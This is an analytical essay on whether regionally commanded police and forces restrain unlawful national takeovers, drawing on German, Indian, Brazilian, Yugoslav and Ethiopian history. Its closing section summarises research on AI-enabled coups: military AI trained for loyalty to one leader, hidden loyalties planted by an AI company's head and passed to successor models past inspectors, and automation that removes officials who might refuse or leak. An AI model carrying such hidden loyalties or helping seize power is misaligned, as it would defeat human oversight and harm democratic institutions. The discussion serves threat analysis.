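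Article 37, known as federal coercion, is the closest successor to the power that Papen used. According to a Bundestag paper, it is reserved for especially serious conflicts and is distinct from ordinary supervision of how states carry out federal law. The government could still appoint a commissioner, and the parliament's research service has examined who might serve and with what status (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2024). But most constitutional lawyers think the government could not send soldiers with the commissioner, because Article 37 does not mention them.

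The main change since 1932 is that the other states have to agree. The Bundesrat needs 35 of its 69 votes to act, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose a chancellor wants to take over one state's police. States with 30 votes approve, states with 25 object, and states with 14 abstain because their coalition governments cannot agree. The chancellor would fall five votes short under Article 37, but could act at once under Article 91, because the objectors would be ten votes short of stopping the takeover.

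Article 91 is therefore the weaker protection, and it covers the police directly. The occupying powers seem to have noticed the danger, since in 1949 they forbade the new government to use that power without their approval. A chancellor who invoked it would have to argue that a state was unable or unwilling to defend the democratic order, much as Papen argued about Prussia. The state could ask the Constitutional Court for a fast ruling, but the Leipzig court declined to give one in 1932, within five days of the takeover.

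### When the state is the one breaking the law

German states have less freedom than American ones to refuse cooperation. They must carry out most federal law, whereas the anti-commandeering rule lets an American governor decline. But this role also makes the national government more dependent on them. For example, state immigration offices and state police are mainly responsible for deportation, according to the Max Planck Society's *A resilient rule of law*. The Federal Police take over at the airport. A chancellor who wanted mass arrests would have to persuade or replace 16 state interior ministers.

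The same explainer is mostly about the opposite danger, a state government that ignores the law. Sarah Stein, a legal scholar at a Max Planck institute in Freiburg, notes there that no government has used federal coercion since 1949 and that the Constitutional Court cannot enforce its judgments without the cooperation of the national government or the state. When an authority defies a lower court, the largest fine is €10,000, which the state usually pays to itself. A draft law would raise the maximum to €25,000, let courts repeat the fine, and send the money elsewhere. Stein also points out that civil servants and police have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, but this safeguard again depends on the people receiving the orders.

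This became a practical question in September 2026, when the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8 percent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt. Three days after the vote, Thiel and Trapp (2026) observed in *„Eine bundesweite Gefahr“* ("a nationwide danger") that attention had turned to the interior ministry, which controls the state's police. The federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, urged officials there to object to any unlawful orders from a future AfD government and mentioned federal coercion, which the leader of the conservatives in the Bundestag also called possible as a last resort. Deutschlandfunk's *Hubig und Frei bringen "Bundeszwang" gegen mögliche Rechtsverstöße einer künftigen Landesregierung* (2026) reports both remarks.

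On December 8, Saxony-Anhalt's state parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund premier with 44 of its 83 votes, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The AfD has 39 seats, so at least five members of other parties voted for him in the secret ballot. The state's domestic intelligence agency classifies the party's local branch as extremist. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the vote a watershed but accepted that it was democratic and lawful.

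Saxony-Anhalt has four votes in the Bundesrat (Chatham House, *The AfD’s victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany*, 2026), far too few to block federal coercion on its own. The other states would decide whether the national government could act against it, as they would if a lawless chancellor moved against a law-abiding state. This is probably the best arrangement anyone has found for telling the two situations apart, because the other states have an interest in the answer but do not work for either side. It could still fail if one party governed both the country and most of the states.

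### India's central police and President's rule

India's constitution gives police and public order to the states, whose forces have over two million officers. But the central government also has about a million people in its own armed police forces, including the Central Reserve Police Force, which it sends to riots, insurgencies and elections. It therefore needs the regular army less to keep order than an American president would.

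The center also influences the state forces through their senior officers, who belong to the Indian Police Service. It recruits and trains these officers, then assigns each to a state for most of their career. A state government can move a police chief to an unimportant post, but only the center can dismiss one. An officer who wants a posting in the capital has reason to stay on good terms with both governments.

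Article 356 of India's constitution lets the center take over a whole state government, an arrangement Indians call President's rule. The president, acting on the national cabinet's advice, can invoke it when satisfied that a state cannot be governed according to the constitution. That judgment usually rests on a report from the state's governor, whom the center appoints. The elected ministers lose their powers, the governor runs the state for the center, and the national parliament can pass the state's laws. Both houses of parliament must approve the takeover within two months. President's rule also gives the center control of the state's police without having to defeat them.

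The framers expected governments to use the article rarely. By a widely quoted count, the national government used it 100 times between January 1950 and March 1994, or 2.3 times a year. In 1977 a new national government removed nine state governments run by its opponents. Indira Gandhi removed nine more after she returned to power in 1980.

Gandhi's earlier emergency, from 1975 to 1977, is the closest Indian parallel to the opening case. After a court voided her election to parliament, she declared a national emergency, censored the press and had more than 100,000 people detained without trial. Most of the police who made the arrests worked for state governments, and her party ran nearly all of those. Tamil Nadu was an exception. Its government criticized the emergency, and some of her opponents took refuge there. She dismissed the state government in January 1976, seven months into the emergency,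 and the state's police then arrested hundreds of members of the party that had run it.

Tamil Nadu's separate police protected people for those seven months. A legal power ended that protection, and the officers changed sides as readily as the Alabama guardsmen had in 1963.

### *S.R. Bommai* and afterwards

In April 1989 the governor of Karnataka reported that the chief minister, S.R. Bommai, had lost his majority. The governor cited letters from 19 legislators, but seven of them soon said they had been misled into signing. Bommai offered to settle the matter with a vote in the assembly. The central government dismissed him instead, and he sued.

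The Supreme Court ruled on his case and five others in *S.R. Bommai v. Union of India* in March 1994. Nine judges heard it and wrote several opinions, which together set these limits:

- Courts can examine whether relevant evidence supported President's rule and whether the center acted in bad faith.
- A vote in the assembly, and not the governor's opinion, should decide whether a state government has a majority.
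- The center may suspend a state's assembly but not dissolve it until both houses of parliament have approved.
- If President's rule is invalid, a court can restore the dismissed government.

The ruling came too late to return Bommai to office, because Karnataka had held an election since. It also left the central government with real power. The judges upheld its removal of three state governments after a mob destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya in 1992, reasoning that a state government that works against secularism is not governing according to the constitution.

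From 1995 to 2021 the center used Article 356 another 29 times, about 1.1 times a year, which is less than half the earlier rate. *Bommai* was one cause. Another was that no party won a majority at any national election from 1989 to 2009, so prime ministers needed regional parties that feared Article 356. In 1999 the center lacked the votes in parliament's upper house to keep control of Bihar and had to restore the state's government within weeks. But dismissals stayed rare after 2014, even though one party then held a majority for ten years. The courts were also willing to use their new power, and in 2016 they restored dismissed governments in Arunachal Pradesh and, after an assembly vote, in Uttarakhand.

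A state with secure control of its own police can defy the central government. In February 2019, agents of the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's national detective agency, came to question Kolkata's police commissioner in a fraud case. The city's police, who answer to the state of West Bengal, forced several of the agents into vans and held them for a few hours. No American governor tried anything like this in 2025 or 2026. The central government went to the Supreme Court rather than dismiss the state government. The court told the commissioner to answer questions in another city and the agents not to arrest him.

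Manipur, on the border with Myanmar, shows why a country might want a power like Article 356. Ethnic fighting that began there in May 2023 killed more than 250 people, and crowds looted thousands of weapons from police armories. Many members of the Kuki minority regarded the state police as partisan, while the police accused the Assam Rifles, a central force, of blocking their way. The chief minister resigned in February 2025, and the center ruled the state for about a year. The center had also ruled Manipur from 1969 to 1972, according to the Hindi news site Prabhasakshi (2026).

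Central forces can also operate there under a separate law that gives soldiers wide powers to shoot and arrest in areas the center declares "disturbed". The law bars anyone from prosecuting them without the center's permission. A state prosecutor in Manipur therefore has much less power over a central soldier than Hennepin County has over an ICE agent. Hindustan Times' *Centre extends Manipur’s ‘disturbed area’ status for six more months* (2026) reports a renewal from October 2026, months after elected ministers had returned to office.

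### Canada, Australia and Switzerland

Canada's provinces are responsible for policing, but eight of the ten hire the federal force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), for some or all of it. A province usually pays 70 percent of the cost, under contracts that run to 2032. The provincial minister sets local priorities, while the federal government employs, trains and promotes the officers. A prime minister who broke the law would therefore be giving orders through the same force that polices much of Saskatchewan. Ontario and Quebec, which have about three-fifths of the population, have their own provincial forces, and Alberta began building one in 2025. Many cities in other provinces also have their own police.

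Canadian law gives the provinces more protection than the contracts suggest. Under the Emergencies Act of 1988, a province keeps control of its police during an emergency, including hired RCMP officers, subject to the terms of the contract. The federal government has used the act once, for nine days in February 2022, against truck drivers blockading central Ottawa. Federal courts later ruled that it had not met the act's conditions. Provinces have no soldiers, but a province's attorney general can demand federal troops to deal with a riot. The head of the armed forces must respond, though the troops stay under federal command. Quebec made such demands in 1970 and 1990.

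Australia's constitution forbids states from raising military forces without the national parliament's consent. Each state has a single police force under its own government. The national government can send troops at a state's request, or without one to protect national interests, but the law generally bars those troops from stopping peaceful protests or strikes. In the best-known deployment, in 1978, soldiers guarded foreign leaders visiting for a summit after a bomb killed three people outside a Sydney hotel.

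An Australian state's governor can dismiss its government, but the prime minister cannot. In 1932 the premier of New South Wales, Jack Lang, defaulted on the state's debts and told officials to keep its revenue away from the national government, which had passed a law to seize it. The governor, who represented the king and not the prime minister, dismissed Lang on May 13. Lang controlled the police and had a large following, but he left quietly. Losing legal office was enough to remove him, as it was for the Prussian government ten weeks later.

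Switzerland limits the national government's forces instead of arming the regions. The national government has very few police of its own, and in 1978 voters rejected a plan for a federal security force. Most of its soldiers are part-time conscripts who go home after a few weeks of training each year. It can intervene in a canton that cannot keep order, as it did in Ticino in 1890 after armed liberals overthrew the cantonal government. But it would have to mobilize thousands of citizens from other cantons to occupy an unwilling one. Everyone would then see what it was planning, and the occupation would depend on the conscripts obeying.

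The army has also done harm when a canton invited it in. In November 1932, Geneva's government asked for troops before an anti-fascist demonstration, and the young recruits shot and killed 13 people.

### What makes a region's forces hard to capture

The size of its police force helped Prussia very little. The police were almost as numerous as the army, but they all answered to one minister, whose ministry was in the national capital, so Papen had to remove only a few men to control the whole force. American police are much harder to take over this way because they have no common commander.

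A national government can also take over a force more easily when the officers already have ties to it. Indian police chiefs and Canadian Mounties could obey a prime minister without changing employers, and an American guardsman has sworn an oath to the president as well as the governor. Police officers in Bavaria, Ontario or New South Wales have no such ties. A national government that took them over would have to send in its own commanders, and the officers might not obey them.

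Legal obstacles worked best when they came before the takeover. The Leipzig court ruled after three months, when the purge was well advanced, and Bommai waited almost five years. The two Indian governments that judges restored in 2016 had been out of office for only a few months. Requiring the other states' consent in advance, as Article 37 does, avoids the delay and does not rely on one panel of judges. But nobody has tested it, and a chancellor who ignored courts might ignore the Bundesrat as well. Even then, every police officer in Germany would know from the missing vote that the order was unlawful, which the officers in Berlin did not know on July 20, 1932.

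These protections work only if the regional government is prepared to give an order. Prussia's ministers had lost an election and doubted their own right to govern, and they gave their police no orders. Severing never tested how many of the 90,000 officers would have fought for the government.

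## Do separately commanded forces stop takeovers or start civil wars?

Prussia's police never had to decide whether to fight the army, but many other forces have. The best data on how they choose come from coups, in which soldiers or officials try to remove a ruler. Rulers who fear their own army often build a second force outside it, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarized police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, and Erica De Bruin of Hamilton College has studied it most closely.

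*Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) introduced a dataset of separately commanded forces from 1960 to 2010. It covers 110 countries and draws on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and memoirs by coup participants (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). The data record who supervised each force, what equipment it had and where it was stationed.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had a second, separately commanded force. Plotters may find it harder to coordinate with officers they rarely meet, or the second force may fight back. De Bruin compared sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that resistance mattered more than coordination problems. Members of a presidential guard expect a new military regime to disband or demote them, so they have a selfish reason to defend the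 old one.

State police might have a similar motive. A president who had seized power would have little reason to keep police who answered to hostile governors, so troopers who expected to lose their jobs or pensions might resist even if they cared little about the constitution. National Guard members have less to fear because they already belong to a federal reserve.

Counterbalancing does not seem to deter coups, however. Creating a new force even raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, probably because the army resents a rival. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's book, reports this pattern for new militias and intelligence services, but not clearly for presidential guards or militarized police. Militarized police helped the governments of Sierra Leone and Cuba survive. Mali's president relied on a militia, and the army overthrew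 him in 1968.

A second force also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. In the Dominican Republic, the army removed a president without bloodshed in 1963, but another coup in 1965 split the armed forces and led to civil war. De Bruin expected the danger to be greatest where several independent forces are stationed near the centers of power. Most American state forces are far from Washington, which should reduce this danger but also makes them less useful against a seizure of power there.

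### Whose rival force?

De Bruin's results provide little direct evidence about governors, because most of the forces in the data answer to the same ruler as the army. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin called it crucial that these forces report to the regime separately from the military chain of command. They protect a ruler from soldiers, but in the opening case the president breaks the law and the soldiers obey, so a presidential guard would be one more force on the president's side. A president who feared that the Army might refuse an unlawful order could counterbalance it by building up a federal police force.

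De Bruin also points out that the book is about traditional military coups, not self-coups, in which an elected leader seizes powers that the constitution withholds. The book deals with countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States.

Rulers who expect a coup are more likely both to create a second force and to face an attempt. De Bruin acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out as the reason attempts follow new forces. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* draws on recent research suggesting that counterbalancing works only at the right moment. If rulers wait until the army is too weak to retaliate, the new forces may get credit for preventing coups when the army's weakness was the cause.

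*When to Expect a Coup D’État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt 2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. It ran more than three million regressions, each with a different mix of variables. A cause passed if at least 90 percent of its estimated effects, allowing for uncertainty, lay on the same side of zero. Slow economic growth and government crises passed. The number of separate military organizations failed, with 51 percent in one version and 62 percent in the other, where 50 percent would mean no consistent direction.

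The test was strict, so failing it does not prove that dividing the military has no effect. It counted all coup attempts, successful or not, so its result is consistent with De Bruin's finding that rival forces do not deter coups. In a note on De Bruin's book, Gutmann asked whether the finding about success would hold under other measures of counterbalancing. Nobody in this debate tested federalism, which was not among the 66 causes.

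### Do federations resist takeovers better?

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, compared federal and unitary democracies. They studied all 105 countries that had been reasonably democratic for at least eight consecutive years between 1974 and 2021. They counted a country as a backslider if its liberal democracy score fell well below its earlier peak and at least two other indexes also showed a decline.

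| | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 18 | 87 |
| Backslid | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Became autocracies after backsliding | 2 of the 4 (50%) | 9 of the 17 (53%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Backsliding was somewhat faster and deeper in the federations, but that difference could also be due to chance. Using measures of regional authority instead of the federal label did not change the result.

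Eighteen federations are too few to detect even a large benefit. If federalism halved the risk of backsliding from 20 to 10 percent, four or more of the 18 would still backslide by chance about one time in ten. Classifying a single country differently can also change the results. The two federal democracies that became autocracies were Venezuela and India, and some specialists think India is still a democracy. If they are right, the federal share in the last row falls from 50 to 25 percent.

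Selection may also bias the comparison. Countries often adopt federalism because they are large or divided, as India did, and such countries might have been more fragile under any constitution. Other federal countries, such as Switzerland and Australia, might have stayed democratic without federalism. We also cannot tell who commands a country's police from the fact that it is federal.

After looking closely at the four federal backsliders, Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism protects democracy only if the states control important functions and enough states are run by people independent of the national leader. The United States and Brazil met both conditions. Venezuela and India met neither, with India's ruling party and its allies controlling 21 of 29 state governments by 2018. The argument is sensible, but each country met both conditions or neither, so these four cases cannot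 show whether one would be enough.

When President Trump tried to overturn his defeat in 2020, the American states relied on their control of elections and courts, and no governor had to send soldiers. Republicans had full control of 22 states, which had 219 electoral votes, short of the 270 he needed. Georgia's Republican secretary of state refused to "find" him 11,780 votes. Trump and his allies lost 61 of 62 lawsuits, most of them in state courts.

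Venezuela is a better test of armed forces. In the early 2000s, police under governors and mayors opposed to President Hugo Chávez protected opposition marches, much as the governor does in the opening case. Chávez's supporters had the National Guard, a national force of about 33,000, and friendly local police on their side. In November 2002, soldiers took over the Caracas metropolitan police, which answered to an opposition mayor. The Supreme Court ordered the government to give the force back, but by 2005 the government firmly controlled the courts too. The opposition's police were too weak to stop Chávez, and a failed coup by part of the military gave him a reason to purge the rest of it.

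*Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* is more pessimistic than Kaufman and colleagues. It concludes that federalism gives no protection "except perhaps in unusual circumstances", because the two levels of government are too entangled for either to insulate itself from the other.

### Brazil: governors' armies on every side

Brazil's states once had their own armies. São Paulo brought in French officers in 1906 to train its Força Pública ("public force"), which later acquired artillery and aircraft. In 1930 Getúlio Vargas, who governed Rio Grande do Sul, lost a presidential election and then took power with the help of rebel soldiers and several states' forces. He closed Congress and replaced nearly all the governors with his appointees.

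On July 9, 1932, São Paulo rose against Vargas and demanded a constitution. Army units in the state joined the Força Pública, along with tens of thousands of volunteers. The rebels had counted on support from Rio Grande do Sul and Minas Gerais, but the leaders of both states sent their forces to fight for Vargas. São Paulo surrendered in early October, after the Força Pública made its own peace. The official death toll was a little over 900, and some estimates are more than twice that.

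Vargas set the date for electing a constitutional assembly before the fighting began. Brazil held the election in 1933 and adopted a constitution the next year. Defenders of the revolt credit it with these results, but at most the war made it harder for Vargas to change his mind.

In 1937 Vargas prepared to cancel a presidential election and rule as a dictator. Governor José Antônio Flores da Cunha of Rio Grande do Sul, who still had a strong state force, opposed him. That October the national government put the force under army command, and Flores da Cunha fled to Uruguay. Vargas closed Congress on November 10. He evidently considered the governor's soldiers a serious enough obstacle to remove first, but he did so with an order and without a fight.

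The same state provides the best example in Brazil of a governor's force defending the constitution. President Jânio Quadros resigned in August 1961, and the three military ministers tried to keep the vice president, João Goulart, from succeeding him. Governor Leonel Brizola fortified his palace with state military police, took over a radio station and broadcast appeals to the whole country. The army's regional commander, General José Machado Lopes, had orders to suppress Brizola but joined him. Goulart took office in September, but only after accepting a new system that gave much of the president's power to a prime minister.

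Brizola's police could not have beaten the army, but they prevented his quick arrest, which kept him on the air during the days when Machado Lopes and other officers were choosing a side. A governor's force can therefore make it easier for national soldiers to refuse an order. But that would not help in the opening case, where every soldier has already decided to obey.

In March 1964 state forces helped to overthrow Brazil's president, João Goulart. The governor of Minas Gerais backed a rebellion by army generals, and the state's military police marched with them. The governors of São Paulo and Guanabara, the state that then contained Rio de Janeiro, also supported the coup. In Pernambuco, soldiers arrested Governor Miguel Arraes, who opposed it. The generals ruled for 21 years. They soon took control of the state forces that had helped them, through decrees in 1967 and 1969 that put the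 military police under an army inspectorate and gave the army a say in choosing police commanders.

Brazil's 1988 constitution returned the state police to elected governors but kept them as a reserve for the army, so like the American National Guard, they have ties to both the state and national governments. They now have around 400,000 members, more than the national armed forces. Many supported President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, and some joined rallies for him despite laws against it. In 2021, 25 of the 27 governors promised to keep their police within the law. São Paulo's governor removed a regional commander who had encouraged people to attend a rally against the Supreme Court.

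Few police joined the protests after Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, so the governors' firmness may have helped. But Kaufman and colleagues more directly credit the national courts, which confirmed the result quickly, and note that the military would not challenge it. The former heads of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to support Bolsonaro's plans, and the Supreme Court convicted him in 2025 of plotting a coup. Those two refusals were a safeguard because the plans depended on military cooperation, and they probably mattered more than anything the governors did.

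On January 8, 2023, a week after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. The capital's military police answer to the governor of the Federal District, Ibaneis Rocha, who had supported Bolsonaro. The police had posted far too few officers, and some stood by as the crowd passed. Lula put a federal official in charge of the district's security that afternoon, and the police cleared the buildings by evening. The Supreme Court suspended Rocha, who had condemned the violence and accepted the election result.

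In Brasília, President Lula had to take over Governor Rocha's police to protect an elected government. If the capital's police had been impossible to federalize, Lula would have had to wait for Rocha or call in the army, whose loyalty many of his advisers doubted. American writers usually worry instead that a president might take over a governor's force for bad reasons.

### Yugoslavia: the republic that kept its weapons

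Yugoslavia was a Communist federation of six republics. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia created a Territorial Defence in each republic, so that local people could keep fighting if an invader defeated the national army. The republics paid for and largely ran these forces, though nobody designed them to restrain the federal government.

Slovenia and Croatia held free elections in the spring of 1990 and chose governments that wanted much more independence. In May the national army ordered the Territorial Defence to move its weapons into army depots. The army collected nearly all of Croatia's weapons. Slovenia's new leaders stopped the transfer after several days, but by then the army had roughly 70 percent of Slovenia's weapons. The leaders then secretly organized a new force from loyal police and Territorial Defence officers, and bought anti-tank weapons abroad.

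In March 1991 the army's leaders asked Yugoslavia's collective presidency to declare a state of emergency, which would have let them use troops against the republics' governments. The presidency had one member from each republic and each of two provinces, and the proposal did not get the five votes it needed. The generals considered acting anyway but did not. The republics' soldiers may have deterred them, though a wish for legal cover and fear of foreign reaction would also explain their decision.

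Slovenia declared independence on June 25, 1991, and the Yugoslav army moved to seize the republic's border posts and main airport. Slovenian forces blocked roads, surrounded barracks and cut off their water and electricity. Several thousand federal soldiers surrendered or deserted. Fighting ended after ten days with fewer than 80 dead, and the army left Slovenia by late October.

The small republic of Slovenia had beaten Yugoslavia's national army, but the army had at first sent only a few thousand soldiers, many of them conscripts who did not know why they were there. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, had the most influence over the federal government and little interest in keeping Slovenia, where few Serbs lived. When the generals wanted a larger attack, his allies would not support it.

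Croatia had lost its weapons and had to build an army largely out of its police. The war there killed about 20,000 people. Slovenia kept its weapons and avoided a war on that scale, but Croatia also differed in having a large Serb minority and territory that Milošević's allies wanted. In Bosnia, the Territorial Defence split along ethnic lines and supplied men and weapons to opposing armies. About 100,000 people died there between 1992 and 1995.

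Bosnia shows a problem with separate command when a region is divided. A local force may refuse to follow its regional government for the same reasons that the region refuses to follow the center. American sheriffs already defy their state governments without violence, and if a governor armed county forces to resist Washington, some of them might side with Washington.

### Ethiopia: from regional police to war

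Ethiopia's 1995 constitution divided the country into regions, mostly along ethnic lines, and let each have its own police. From about 2007 the regions also created "special forces", which had rifles and military training and sometimes fought rebels, though the constitution did not clearly allow such forces. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which dominated the national government for 27 years, tolerated them while it controlled most regional governments through its coalition.

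Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018 and pushed the TPLF out of power in the capital. It retreated to Tigray, its home region, which had about one in twenty of Ethiopia's people but many experienced officers. In 2020 Abiy's government postponed the national election because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Tigray's leaders said his mandate ended with his term, and held their own regional election in September. The federal government declared that election void and cut off money to Tigray's leadership. Each side could make a constitutional argument for ignoring the other's authority.

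On the night of November 3, Tigrayan forces attacked the bases of the army's Northern Command, which held a large share of its heavy weapons. The TPLF said it had acted to prevent a federal attack. Abiy sent in the army, the neighboring Amhara region sent its own special forces and militias to help, and Eritrea's army also invaded. Together they captured Tigray's capital within a month, but Tigrayan forces retook it in June 2021 and advanced to within about 200 kilometers of Addis Ababa. Government drones helped drive them back.

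The two sides made peace in November 2022. Estimates of the death toll run as high as several hundred thousand, including many civilians who died of hunger or lack of medical care. Tigray's leaders agreed to disarm, but two years later demobilization had hardly begun.

Tigray's leaders had a force strong enough that they were tempted to resist and the federal government was alarmed, but not strong enough to win. The heavy weapons it captured made it much more dangerous. They also gave the TPLF a reason to strike first, because the army might have moved them out of reach if the TPLF had waited.

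In April 2023 the federal government ordered all regions to dissolve their special forces and move their members into the army or the police. The government had good reason to want a single army after such a war, but many people in Amhara feared being defenseless against Tigray, which still had its fighters. Protests followed, and some members of the special forces left with their weapons to join a militia movement called Fano. By August the militias had entered several major towns, and the government declared a state of emergency. The insurgency was still going on two years later.

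A force that protects a regional government from the center can also threaten that government, as Amhara's special forces had already done. In June 2019, gunmen loyal to the region's security chief, who had been expanding those forces, killed Amhara's president. The same evening, a bodyguard shot dead the head of the national army in Addis Ababa. The federal government called the killings an attempted coup against the regional government.

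### When did the forces make a difference?

| Episode | What the regional force did | Effect on the national government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, 1932 | Fought for a constitution | Did not deter or defeat it | Surrender after three months |
| Rio Grande do Sul, 1937 | Passed to army command | Delayed it at most | Dictatorship |
| Rio Grande do Sul, 1961 | Protected a defiant governor | Helped defeat the military ministers after the army split | Goulart took office with reduced powers |
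| Minas Gerais, 1964 | Marched with rebel generals | Helped overthrow it | 21 years of military rule |
| Brasília, 2023 | Let a mob through | Failed to protect it | Federal takeover of the police |
| Slovenia, 1991 | Surrounded the army's bases | Defeated it | Independence |
| Tigray, 2020–22 | Attacked army bases and fought a war | Provoked it, then threatened the capital | Peace agreement after mass death |
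| Amhara, from 2020 | Fought beside the army, then partly rebelled | Joined it, then provoked it | Continuing insurgency |

None of these forces clearly deterred the national government, though successful deterrence might leave no event to list. A region clearly gained twice, in 1961, when national soldiers changed sides, and in 1991, when the people who controlled the army did not much want to win. A president with a fully obedient army and a strong reason to hold on would have neither weakness.

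Other regions often supplied the central government with soldiers. São Paulo faced men from Minas Gerais and Rio Grande do Sul, and Tigray faced men from Amhara. These regions saw a rival in trouble, or a chance to gain land or influence, whereas Madison expected an attack on one state to alarm the rest. The use of Texas soldiers in Chicago was a much milder example.

The forces also mostly fought for their own region or people. Brazil was the only case where some of them fought over who should govern the whole country, and there they overthrew presidents as well as defending one. Slovenia wanted to leave Yugoslavia, so its victory did not protect Croats or Bosnians.

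### Would stronger state forces make civil war more likely?

Gardner (2026) argues that a federation whose governments disagree about basic political commitments is likely to suffer escalating and perhaps intractable conflict. Armed regions make such conflict more dangerous, because each side has to consider what the other might do later. A president who expects a governor's force to grow has a reason to seize it now, and a governor who expects to lose the force has a reason to use it first. They may fight even if both prefer peace, because neither can make a promise that the other will believe.

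Attempts to disarm a region are especially dangerous. Vargas succeeded in 1937 by acting quickly against an isolated governor. The Yugoslav army took most of Slovenia's weapons, but this made Slovenia's leaders determined to replace them. Ethiopia's government provoked a rebellion when it tried to disarm a region that had been its ally. A country that gives its regions strong forces may be unable to take them back safely, even if the national government obeys the law.

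Whether the forces are worth this risk depends on how often they would prevent a takeover and how often they would turn an ordinary dispute into a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance of an attempted takeover in the next fifty years, and that stronger state forces would cut its chance of success from 60 to 40 percent. The forces would then have a 1 percent chance of preventing a dictatorship. If they also had a 1 percent chance of causing a civil war, the country would gain only if a dictatorship were worse than a civil war. Disputes between presidents and governors are far more common than attempted takeovers, so even a very small chance that each turns violent can outweigh the benefit.

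Defenders of separately commanded forces can reply that Ethiopia and Yugoslavia were poor, ethnically divided or already breaking apart, and that American states are not. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the National Guard's existence will lead to war, since the Guard has served under governors for more than a century since the Dick Act without starting one. But the Guard has been safe partly because presidents can easily take it over. A governor whose soldiers will probably follow a federal order has little reason to risk a confrontation, and a president has little reason to attack those soldiers first. Reforms that made the Guard harder for presidents to take over would strengthen the check on them but remove some of that safety.

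Police refusal carries much less of this danger. A closed jail gives a president no reason to fear an attack, and a governor can reopen it the next day if the dispute ends. Brizola's radio station and the American election offices of 2020 had the same advantage, though Brizola also needed armed police to keep the station on the air.

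## What happens to the check when AI replaces federal soldiers and officials?

Governor Brizola prevailed in 1961 because an army general changed sides, and Slovenia won in 1991 partly because thousands of federal soldiers surrendered or deserted. A machine would not change sides, surrender or desert unless someone had designed it to. The opening case, in which every federal soldier and official obeys an unlawful order, was deliberately extreme, but AI could make it realistic.

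### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so some power stays spread out even where no constitution requires it. If AI could do all their work, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

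The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. By one estimate, the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, that company could run the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers.

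Davidson and colleagues argue that such AI makes a coup easier in three ways. The most direct is open loyalty to one leader. A president might insist that military AI obey the commander in chief, and its developers might then train it to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Correct behavior is hard to specify, and during a war few people would want to delay a new weapon over a question that sounds theoretical.

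AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could train a model to secretly serve them and to pass that loyalty on to every model it helps build, until some of those models control weapons. Inspectors might miss it, especially if the company understood AI much better than they did. This threatens presidents as much as governors, because the AI could be loyal to someone outside government.

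The remaining risk is that a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves, perhaps citing security, and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. They could do this even if every soldier were still human.

Plotters would not have to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite De Bruin's examples of coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana, because other forces did not step in. A federation should be harder to seize this way. If a small automated force seized Washington, Ohio's troopers would still have a lawful commander in Columbus, and governing fifty states would take a much larger force than capturing one city.

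### What AI adds to a president's power

Presidents may gain a good deal from AI before it can replace any soldiers. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes five ways this could happen and argues that tools available now or within the next few years are enough for all of them. Each would also affect the states.

| Mechanism | What AI would let a president do | Likely effect on the states |
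|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Cite constant AI-driven attacks as grounds for emergency action | More occasions to mobilize the Guard without governors' consent |
| Perfect enforcement | Detect and act on nearly every violation of a law | Less need for local police to find suspects |
| Information dominance | Send every citizen tailored messages in huge volume | Harder for a governor's call to resist to reach people or convince them |
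| National security "black box" | Act within minutes through secret systems that few people understand | Lawsuits begin after the operation is over |
| Control of the executive branch | Apply the president's preferences to decisions at every level | Fewer federal officials who delay, leak or resign |

Information dominance would weaken the strongest part of the theory, which is that a governor's public order helps people resist by showing each of them that others are refusing too. If their phones fill with convincing reports that the other governors have already given in, they will expect less support and take fewer risks.

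Presidents of both parties have been frustrated that they cannot supervise all of the nearly three million people who work in the executive branch. The last mechanism removes this obstacle. Rozenshtein imagines a model that has learned the president's views from speeches and orders and checks every memo against them. As an early step in this direction, he cites the use of a Meta AI model in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

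Even partial automation reduces the number of people who might object to an unlawful operation or expose it, and a governor who doesn't hear about an operation can't prepare for it. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a military program that analyzes video, can do work that once took 2,000. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing an unlawful operation, exposure would be practically certain with 2,000 people but only about 18 percent likely with 20. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up, and that the government will design its AI to keep secrets.

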